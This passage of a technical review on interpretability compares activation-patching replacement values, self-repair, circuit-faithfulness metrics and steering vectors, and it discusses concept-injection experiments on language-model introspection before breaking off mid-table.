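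Interaction is rare in networks built by Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformer weights so that researchers know the algorithm in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the absolute value of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the component and its bypass seldom feed into the same nonlinear step. Success on these networks is therefore weak evidence that a patching method will work when there is interaction in a trained model.

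### Interaction between heads

The IOI circuit is a useful test because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of its heads by ablating them in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompts used unrelated names. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
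|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the model, yet noising it lowers the clean run's logit difference by only 0.29. Restoring head 9.6 improves the corrupted run, but noising it also improves the clean run, so noising alone would make an important name mover look harmful. Restoring head 8.6 or 5.5 has almost no effect in a corrupted run, which contains no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to use, but noising either head lowers the clean run's logit difference by more than 1.

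These are averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs exceeded the absolute value of its mean. The sign of INT is also not enough to identify a head's role. Wang and colleagues identified backup name movers, heads that take over when the name movers are ablated. Four of them behave much like name movers and have negative INT, which suggests redundancy, but three of these four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another backup head, 10.2, has an INT of only −0.07, but its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

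Finding such relationships requires patching several components at once. For components A and B, the joint effect is

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the interaction between the two. In the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 in GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each MLP partly covers for the other. In IOI, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact and favour the wrong name once it is gone.

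Larger groups of heads have their own interactions, and 26 heads form about 67 million groups of two or more, too many to measure. Measuring INT for a single head takes only four runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT as a sign of context dependence instead of trying to remove it. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, had made a similar case in medicine, where statisticians often treat the interaction term as a nuisance.

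### Self-repair and importance scores

A negative INT can arise because later components compensate for a patch. In the Chinchilla experiments, where later layers recovered roughly 70% of the lost score, McGrath and colleagues traced the recovery to a later attention layer contributing more and late MLPs suppressing the model's top token less than usual. The model compensated even though Google DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads.

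Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and general text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the patch, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a patch removes a direct contribution of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed it, though the repair was usually incomplete. It also varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

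Some of this repair involves no backup component. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a scale S proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest shortens the vector, so the division by the new scale S' amplifies everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE

If the correct token's logit is 10, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S' is 1.02, then Δlogit = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

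They also describe "anti-erasure". For example, an early component might add x to a logit, and a later one might subtract 0.7x in response. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3x and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has taken over its role. The example also shows that self-repair and INT are different quantities. Both terms are proportional to the early component's output, so noising and denoising each give 0.3x and INT is zero.

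Because of self-repair, a small ablation score is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. In most layers of Chinchilla, the ablation score correlated only weakly with the direct effect. If later components fully replaced a head, the score would be consistent with the head being either irrelevant or important but replaceable. Self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery, where researchers mainly need to decide which components to include. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, and these remain visible after partial repair. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out, because the amount of repair differs between them.

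### Why effect sizes depend on the replacement value

The amount of repair depends on which activation the experimenter patches in. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, had its largest direct effects. The normalisation scale shrank on 90.66% of them after a resampled patch, on 98.75% after a mean patch and on all of them after a zero patch. For another head in that layer, a zero patch sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

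Interaction also depends on the replacement value. In y = m × b, with b changing from 0 to 1, moving m from 0 to 1 gives an INT of 1, and moving it from 0 to 5 gives an INT of 5. A more distant value does not always increase INT, because the bound limits INT but does not determine it. In the AND gate, y = ReLU(m + b − 1), INT is 1 for both replacements. But with b = 0, setting m to 1 leaves the output at 0, while setting it to 5 raises the output to 4. The distant value therefore makes the component look sufficient by itself, although it never is at its natural values.

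For a mean patch or a chosen vector, the split into PIE and INT is not defined in the usual way, because no second prompt produces the written value and so the rest of the network cannot be run on one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point this out about the mean patches in the original IOI study. Y(a) − Y(a, h) is still the correct effect of writing h into the clean run. But a resampled patch and a steering vector that each have an effect of 1.3 change the network in different ways, and a ranking that mixes them can reflect the distance of each replacement as much as the importance of each component.

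## Resampled, averaged, noised and zeroed replacement values

Most patching studies take the replacement value from another prompt, an average over many prompts, or a run on noisy embeddings, or they set it to zero. In the table, f^c(x) is the output of component c on prompt x, D is the reference distribution, and ε is random noise on the embeddings of chosen tokens.

| Value | Formula | Question it answers | Main weakness |
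|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | f^c(x̃), with x̃ drawn from D | How does the output change if the component responds to x̃ instead of x? | Inserts definite information about x̃ |
| Mean | average of f^c(x̃) over D | How much does the output depend on what the component varies across D? | May resemble no activation the model computes |
| Noised | f^c(x + ε) | How does the output change if the component responds to garbled tokens? | Feeds the network inputs unlike any in training |
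| Zero | 0 | What does the rest of the network do if the component adds nothing? | Also removes the constant part that later layers expect |

### The case for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2022, is an influential defence of resampling. It tests an explanation of a network's behaviour by treating it as a claim about which activations an experimenter can swap without changing that behaviour. Suppose a researcher claims that one head in the IOI circuit passes on only the name that occurs twice. On a prompt that repeats "John", the experimenter replaces the head's output with its outputs from many other prompts that repeat "John", and checks whether the model behaves as before. If the explanation gives a component no role, the replacement can come from any prompt in the dataset. A drop in performance counts against the explanation.

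Zero and the mean are less suitable for this test because the model may never compute either of them, and training doesn't constrain how later layers respond to values that never occur. For example, suppose a model estimates house prices, and one of its components has no effect on the estimate at any value the component naturally takes. Setting the component to its mean, which it never outputs, might still raise the estimate by $10,000. This would increase the error on houses the model already overprices, making the component look useful, and reduce the error on houses the model underprices, making the component look harmful. A resampled patch would correctly leave the estimate unchanged.

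Patching with zero can also hide a component's importance. A network trained with dropout may learn to switch on a backup whenever a component outputs zero. A zero patch would trigger that backup and leave the score unchanged, whereas a resampled patch would not trigger it and would send a wrong value to the later layers, lowering the score.

Resampling has a further advantage when the experimenter pairs each x with a prompt that shares nearly all its tokens. If the two prompts differ in a single name, the patch changes only what depends on that name and leaves the grammar and sentence template unchanged. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) base all their evaluations on such pairs in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts inside language models. They note that several research groups have defended this kind of patch because it sets components only to values they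 would really take.

### The reference distribution sets the question

Even among resampled values, the choice of prompts changes what a patch can find. For "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to", an experimenter could draw on either of these sets:

| | Swapped giver | Unrelated names |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "John and Mary went out; Mary gave a drink to" | "Alice and Bob went out; Carol gave a drink to" |
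| Shared with the original prompt | Sentence, both names, the fact that one name repeats | Sentence, positions of the names |
| Different | Which name repeats, and so who receives the drink | Every name, and whether any name repeats |
| Invisible to the patch | Processing that only registers a repetition | Processing common to all sentences of this form |

A head that merely signals a repetition shows an effect only when the replacement activations come from prompts with unrelated names. This is why one of the IOI circuit's induction heads ranked much higher with unrelated names than with swapped ones. Both rankings come from natural activations and correct interventions.

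Zhang and Nanda found that the results also depended on which tokens they corrupted. The sweep that changed the second "John" had missed two of the three name movers. When they instead put random names in the opening clause, almost every combination of corruption method and metric detected all three. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces who the recipient is or where that name stands, while changing the opening clause shows where the model processes the names themselves. They advise trying different tokens where a task allows it.

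Mueller and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own benchmark. They point out that if the counterfactual prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the recipient over a random name rather than simply producing the recipient. Their datasets therefore pair each prompt with a fixed counterfactual, so that every method is tested on the same task.

A mean patch also depends on the reference distribution. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that resampling and averaging both delete the information that varies across the distribution and preserve what is constant. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on IOI prompts that name the recipient first and (2, −1) on those that name the recipient second. If the two kinds are equally common, the mean is (2, 0). Patching in this mean removes the information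 about order but keeps the 2, which later layers might use to predict that a name comes next. The head's mean over ordinary web text might be (0.1, 0), and patching in that value would remove nearly all of both signals.

### What else a resampled activation brings in

A resampled activation removes information about the current prompt and also inserts misleading information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as though it were another input. The inserted information can also combine with what remains from the prompt into a mixture that never occurred in training.

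They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, and the KL divergence from the correct, fully confident answer would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's value with its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite.

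Whether the false information in a resampled activation is a defect depends on the purpose of the experiment. In the John and Mary experiment, the researcher wants the inserted activation to encode that the recipient is John, so that they can follow that information to the output. If the researcher instead wants to measure how much the model needs a component, the false information distorts the result, because the score combines the effect of removing the correct information with the effect of adding false information.

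A natural activation can also be unnatural in its new surroundings. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost fully, so nearly any overwrite produces a combination that the network would not produce by itself. They do not regard every such combination as harmful, because the mismatch does not affect the score if later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way.

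The mismatch tends to be worse when the two prompts have different words in the same positions. All the greater-than prompts in Li and Janson's experiments follow one template, so two random prompts differ only in the subject and the year. IOI prompts follow several templates, so an activation from a verb in one sentence may replace one from a comma in another. Resampling at random did relatively little damage in the greater-than task and much more in IOI.

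Matched prompts avoid much of this trouble, but some behaviours have no suitable match. Li and Janson give several examples:

- Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word one position to the right, so most activations in one prompt have no proper counterpart in the other.
- Reversing two steps in a set of walking directions changes the tokens at many positions.
- Misspelling a word can change how many tokens it occupies.

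Matched prompts are harder to find for broader questions. For example, there is no obvious matched prompt for "ensures correct grammar" across ordinary text. A matched prompt may also remove too little information. It shares most of its tokens with x, so its activation can still carry information about x that helps the model.

### Means and zeros

Averaging removes the specific information that a resampled activation carries about another prompt, but it can produce a vector with no natural meaning. For example, if a component represents the seven days of the week as points around a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. Later layers might treat the centre as "no particular day", or they might respond to it arbitrarily.

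Li and Janson show that the mean is the constant that minimises the squared error in the model's output if that output is a linear function of the component, with coefficients independent of the component's value. This is not guaranteed for a nonlinear network, where the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute.

Averaging is also difficult when prompts vary in length, as IOI prompts do. Researchers usually compute a separate average for each token position, so if only one prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, and the patch removes nothing. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

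Zero needs no reference distribution, so it is the easiest replacement value to use, but it is also the hardest to justify. If a component's output normally lies between 9 and 11, later layers have learned to work with a value of about 10. A zero patch removes this constant as well as the variation around it, and most of the patch's effect may come from removing the constant. Training with dropout could teach the network to treat zero as a sign that a component has stopped working. However, Li and Janson point out that this produces a different network, and that dropout encourages it to spread each computation over many components, which makes behaviour harder to locate.

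### Gaussian noise and token swaps

Adding noise to the embeddings was an early way to avoid using a second prompt. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues patched clean activations into a noisy run, so the noise affected everything around the patch. In a noising experiment, the replacement values are the activations computed from the noisy embeddings.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping key tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark for another. They scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. For factual recall, they used 145 prompt pairs, on which GPT-2 XL was right 49.0% of the time. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Across the different numbers of layers they restored, this peak was two to five times as high as with swapped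 subjects.

A sharper peak alone is not a sign of error, since token swaps gave the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Zhang and Nanda therefore looked inside the IOI circuit for signs that noise had disturbed the mechanism.

Head 0.10 helps on clean prompts by attending from the second "John" to the first and marking the repetition. Under noise, it appeared harmful on two of the three metrics, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise affects early layers most because those layers receive the noisy embeddings directly.

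On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the recipient's name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names kept this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. Noise divided the weight between the names, with 0.26 on the recipient and 0.21 on the giver.

That near-even division is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because an intact model that could not tell which name had been repeated might divide its attention the same way. A restoration experiment gives stronger evidence. After a name swap, restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). The same restoration recovered only 0.49 after noise, so something else must have interfered with the name movers.

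Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters. They recommend swapping tokens whenever possible and using noise only for tasks where tokens do not line up or lack close equivalents.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's alternative is to look for the constant that does the least damage. They ask how well the model could have performed on a task without any information from the component, and define the replacement as

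a* = argmin over a of E[ L( f(x | do(f^c(x) = a)), f(x) ) ]

where L is a loss function, in their experiments usually the KL divergence between the patched output and the original one, and the average runs over the prompts of the task. The formula has no general closed solution. They start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*, the best constant. Random resampling, for example, draws from a set of constants, so its expected loss is the average of theirs. If one constant gives an average loss of 0.2 and another gives 0.6, drawing them equally often gives 0.4, while a* gives 0.2 or less. The mean and zero are also constants, so neither can have a lower expected loss than a*.

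Neither a random resample nor the optimal constant gives the model any information about x, so any additional loss under resampling cannot come from lost information. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing, in which the resampled value gives the model misleading information.

The loss on IOI was measured for each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. The matched prompts in the table replace the names with random, distinct ones.

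| Replacement | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean, random-name prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean, IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

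For the median component, replacing random resampling with a better constant removed more than 80% of the loss. Activations from matched prompts came much closer to the optimal constant on that measure, although their mean loss was still about eight times as high. The two methods evidently give similar losses for a typical component but very different losses for a few. Ranking components by optimal constants also came closest to the ranking by matched prompts, and it required no second prompt.

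Optimal constants can also replace noise in causal tracing. Li and Janson fitted a constant to replace the subject's embeddings on 60% of a set of factual prompts and tested it on the rest. GPT-2 XL's average probability for the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant, compared with 12.3% under noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the probability lost with the constant, while recovery under noise peaked at 20.2%. For windows of five attention layers centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant thus separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly, though there is no independent record of where the model recalls these facts.

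A weakness of this method is that a* is a constant the experimenter chooses by fitting it to data, and the model may never produce it. The fitting selects whichever value keeps the loss low, which might be a neutral value or one that switches on a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think that many such dormant mechanisms are unlikely in a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a reason for more caution. A low optimal loss shows that the model can manage without information from the component once a helpful constant is in place, but not that the component was idle in the ordinary run.

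### Circuit scores and the MIB benchmark

These choices matter most when researchers test a whole circuit by overwriting everything outside it. Wang and colleagues did this with mean patches and reported that their IOI circuit preserved 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with variations that all seemed reasonable. They identified six choices in such an experiment, including the replacement value and the token positions, and found that seven published studies each used a different combination.

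Replacing the mean patches with resampled ones lowered the score, but the difference was statistically significant only for patches on whole components, not on individual connections between them. Computing the mean over more prompts steadily raised the score. Patching individual connections gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the test took the circuit's token positions into account. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test best represents the circuit Wang and colleagues had proposed.

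The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.5 = 70%. Dividing first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives a substantially higher score for their circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

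To find out whether one method is simply right, Miller and colleagues used networks compiled with Tracr, where the algorithm is known. One of these networks outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". The only information the network uses from one connection, between the input and an attention head, is the position of each token. Position does not differ between prompts, so a resampled patch has no effect and the connection is left out of the circuit, whereas a zero patch erases the position and makes the output wrong, so the connection is included.

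Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three automated search methods that all relied on resampling or approximations to it. The methods appeared to make mistakes, but the study had used the circuit required under zero patches as the correct answer. Miller and colleagues found that modified versions of all three methods perfectly recovered the circuit required under resampling. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a correct circuit. For IOI, they recommend zero patches to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean patches to those who take that behavior as given. Zero patches need care in a trained network, where they can also break things unrelated to names.

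By 2025, standard benchmarks had made testing more uniform, but results still depended on the patch. Mueller and colleagues evaluate every circuit in the MIB benchmark with matched prompts. They mainly compare circuits by the gap between their recovery score and a perfect 1, across circuit sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A gap of zero is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. The table shows some results for edge attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients. Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion) are open models.

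| Task and model | Search with matched prompts | Search with means | Search with optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | not run |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | not run |

Matched prompts beat means in ten of the eleven combinations of task and model and tied in the other. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because a search with matched prompts closely resembles the evaluation. The comparison with optimal constants only partly tests Li and Janson's method, because Mueller and colleagues saved computation by fitting the constants separately instead of learning them together with the circuit. They found exact optimal ablation impractical for larger models.

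MIB includes one test that does not score circuits by patching. It uses a network trained to implement a known IOI circuit and measures how reliably each method ranks the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The same gradient method scored 0.78 with mean activations, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with matched prompts. These differences are small and come from a single network, but matched prompts lost their advantage once the evaluation stopped using them.

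## Inserting a vector chosen by the experimenter

In chosen-vector insertion, the experimenter decides what the vector should represent and builds it to match, whereas with resampled and mean patches the experimenter controls the inserted activations only by choosing the prompts.

### Building the vector

Most chosen vectors still start from recorded activations. The commonest recipe is a difference of class means:

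v = (average h on prompts with the property) − (average h on prompts without it)

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 sentences that express an abstract concept, such as betrayal, with 20 that express a contrasting one. For a single noun, it subtracts the average activation over 50 other words from the noun's own activation. Whatever the two sets of prompts share cancels out, but the vector keeps every difference between them, including any the researcher did not want.

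Function vectors and task vectors compress a task instead of a concept. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, test both. They start from prompts that show the model several worked examples, such as words paired with their antonyms, and leave the last pair unfinished. To build a function vector, the experimenter averages each attention head's output over many such prompts and adds up the averages ā for a selected set of heads A:

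v = Σ ā(j), over heads j in A

To select the heads, the experimenter scrambles the examples so that they no longer show the task, patches in one head's average output at a time, and keeps the heads that do most to restore the right answer. A task vector is simpler: the whole hidden state at one layer on a prompt with five examples. Strictly speaking, it is a resampled activation, but researchers select it to carry a task and insert it into prompts that contain no examples.

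Researchers can also look for a direction instead of an average. The weights of a linear probe form a vector that points from one class towards the other. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, supplies thousands of candidates, which researchers label by the inputs that activate them. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, recorded hidden states on 20,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages, extracted the 150 directions along which the states varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, computed some of their directions from the unembedding matrix by averaging the rows for tokens that typically open one kind of response and subtracting the average for tokens that open another.

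### Writing it into the run

The experimenter can replace the state, add to it, or set a single coordinate. With d as a direction of length 1 and t as the target value, the three operations are:

```
replacement        h̃ = v
addition           h̃ = h + αv
one coordinate     h̃ = h + (t − d·h) d
```

Suppose that a state has two dimensions, that d = (1, 0), and that two prompts produce the states (3, 4) and (−1, 2).

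| Operation | First prompt | Second prompt | What survives at this location |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (−1, 2) | Everything |
| Add 5d | (8, 4) | (4, 2) | Every difference between the prompts |
| Set the coordinate along d to 5 | (5, 4) | (5, 2) | Differences in the other coordinate |
| Replace with 5d | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | Nothing |

Adding a vector to the activation is the soft intervention described earlier. Replacing the activation entirely erases the most, though only at the patched layer and token position. Da Silva and colleagues cover both operations with one formula, which in slightly altered notation is h̃ = βh + αv, where h is the original activation and v is the chosen vector. Function vectors are added to the activation (β = 1), and task vectors replace it (β = 0).

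Setting a coordinate can also erase information. Srivastav set the language coordinate to its average over the calibration sentences, which amounts to a mean patch along a single direction. On Chinese prompts, Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model, normally wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese. Erasing the coordinate in the last layer lowered this to 17.6%, as the model mostly switched to English. Erasing it in early or middle layers changed nothing.

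### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer at which to add the vector by trying many. In the same Qwen model, which has 24 layers, Srivastav could turn English responses into fluent Chinese at layers 17 to 23. The change was hard to produce at layer 12, and at layer 24 the output tended to collapse into repetition. Depending on the experiment, a researcher may add the vector only at the tokens of one sentence or at every token the model generates. In the second case, the vector is still active while the model writes its answer, which complicates any experiment that treats the answer as a report.

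Strength is harder to compare because studies measure it in different units. Hahami and colleagues scale each vector to length 1, so a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 4. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, multiply by the typical length of the model's own states at that layer, so a strength of 4 adds a vector four times as long as the state it joins. In Srivastav's experiments, a strength of 1 moves the state by the average distance between the two languages, and good English-to-Chinese switching at layer 17 took a strength of 3. Srivastav also reports a measure that allows comparison across studies:

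ρ = ‖h̃ − h‖ / ‖h‖

This is the size of the change relative to the original state. A raw strength does not transfer between models, even within one study. Galeone and colleagues built their directions in the same way for each model but needed a strength of 15 in Gemma 2-2B, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model.

### What a chosen vector can show

An experimenter who chooses the vector knows where the inserted content came from and can make sure that nothing in the prompt suggests it. This helps when testing whether a model can report on its own hidden states, because the researcher needs a correct answer to compare the report with, and natural activations rarely come with one. For example, an activation copied from a prompt about the ocean also carries that prompt's grammar, length and tone.

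An experimenter can also vary the strength of a chosen vector to measure a dose-response curve, whereas a resampled patch would give a single point. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma 2-2B always surrounded it with the marks that set off a block of code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the unembedding row for those marks from the row for an opening brace and added the result at layers 20 to 25. The marks appeared for every query below a strength of 2.5 and for none above 3.5, while all the answers stayed correct. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the state.

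Inserting a chosen vector requires no matching prompt, so the same vector can go into any text, including the misspelled words and reversed directions for which matched prompts are hard to find. Experimenters insert a function vector into a prompt with no worked examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector has supplied what the examples normally supply.

Inserting a chosen vector directly tests sufficiency. A denoising patch also tests sufficiency, but for everything the activation contains, whereas a chosen vector can test one direction at a time. The unsteered Qwen model wrote no Chinese on English prompts. Adding the language direction at layer 18 with a strength of 5 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, so the direction is enough to switch the language in that model, at that layer and strength.

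### Why a working vector can mislead

A vector may control a behaviour without being part of how the model normally produces it. In the John and Mary experiment, let u be a token's row in the unembedding matrix, and add α(u_Mary − u_John) to the hidden state just before the unembedding. The logit difference rises by

α × ‖u_Mary − u_John‖²

The squared length is positive whenever the two rows differ. If it is 2 and the logit difference starts at −3, any α above 1.5 gives "Mary" the higher logit. Adding the same vector would also raise "Mary" relative to the other name after a sentence about volcanoes, and even in an untrained network. This follows from the algebra of the last step, whether or not the model can identify a recipient. When the vector is added in an earlier layer, the effect is less automatic, but it could still run through a hidden pathway.

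One vector may also combine several features. Galeone and colleagues computed a difference of means between questions about invented places, people or events and questions about real ones. This direction favoured a mixture of tokens with no clear common meaning, which they attribute to differences in prompt structure. Function vectors can be just as broad. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for naming a country's capital had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

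Unlike with resampling, the experimenter can choose the strength of the intervention, and can keep adjusting it until an effect appears. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 2,048 settings per task, each scored on 50 word pairs, and some will look good by luck. A result is more convincing if the researcher chooses the setting on one set of prompts and measures the effect on another.

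### Matched controls

Several controls guard against these problems, and each leaves something open.

| Control | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write the original state back, or add with α = 0 | Whether the patching code alone changes the output | Any problem with the vector |
| Random vector of equal length | Whether any disturbance of this size has the effect | Effects shared by all meaningful directions |
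| Vector for an unrelated concept, at equal length | Whether the effect depends on the concept | A part that the two vectors have in common |
| Same vector, unrelated question | Whether the vector pushes every answer the same way | Shifts too small to change an answer |

Random vectors are the most common control and a fairly easy one to pass. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which means they are nearly perpendicular. A random vector therefore has only a very small component along any particular direction that later layers use. At the layer and strength where the language direction produced 99.4% Chinese characters, random vectors of equal length produced 2.7%. The control is still worth running, because Srivastav found that adding random vectors in the late layers of a small Llama model also changed the output language.

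Directions built from unrelated words are a stricter control than random directions, because later layers respond to them. Galeone and colleagues ran both controls on the code-block marks, and none of the 100 random directions or 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs removed the marks.

### Concept injection

The best-known use of a chosen vector is an experiment on whether language models can report what is in their own hidden states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. It has four steps:

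1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record the hidden state just before its response. Subtract the average state over other words. Lindsey did this for 50 words.
2. Start a new conversation, explain that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the trial begins until the end of the response.
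4. Have another language model grade the response. To count as a success, it must be coherent, affirm an injected thought, name the right concept, and affirm the thought before mentioning the concept.

The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, the production models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Models without the final stages of training had high false-positive rates and did no better with an injection than without one.

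Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At low strengths the model usually answered that nothing had happened. At high strengths the concept dominated the output. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote about what was good for it instead of answering the question. At even higher strengths the text became garbled. In some failures the vector clearly affected the output but the answer was still wrong, as when an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

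Lindsey ran several of the controls in the table. Injection did not make the model answer "yes" more often to other questions whose right answer was "no". Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, when the model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, but the words the model named followed no pattern. The model may therefore detect unusual states in general, even when it has no basis for naming their content.

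The wording of the question also mattered. The success rate stayed at 18% when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which let it mention the injected word without claiming a detection. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

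Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* varied the position of the inserted vector. The researcher forced an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's response, then asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but did so less often when the researcher had added the word's vector before the forced response. Adding the vector during the later question had no similar effect. If the vector only made Claude more likely to agree, the effect would not obviously depend on position in this way.

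### The entropy objection

*Introspection or entropy?* argues for a simpler explanation of the detection results, in which injection makes the model less certain of every answer, so a firm "no" becomes a weak one and sometimes turns into "yes". The vector is still active as the model continues, which makes the injected word a likely way to complete the sentence. The post calls this second step concept leakage.

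This explanation predicts a firm "no" whenever there is no injection, so the absence of false positives is not evidence against it. The results on Lindsey's unrelated questions are evidence against it, but weaker evidence than they seem. Let g be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and suppose injection raises g by 3 on two questions.

| Question | g before | Chance of "yes" | g after | Chance of "yes" |
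|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the Earth flat?" | −6 | 0.2% | −3 | 5% |
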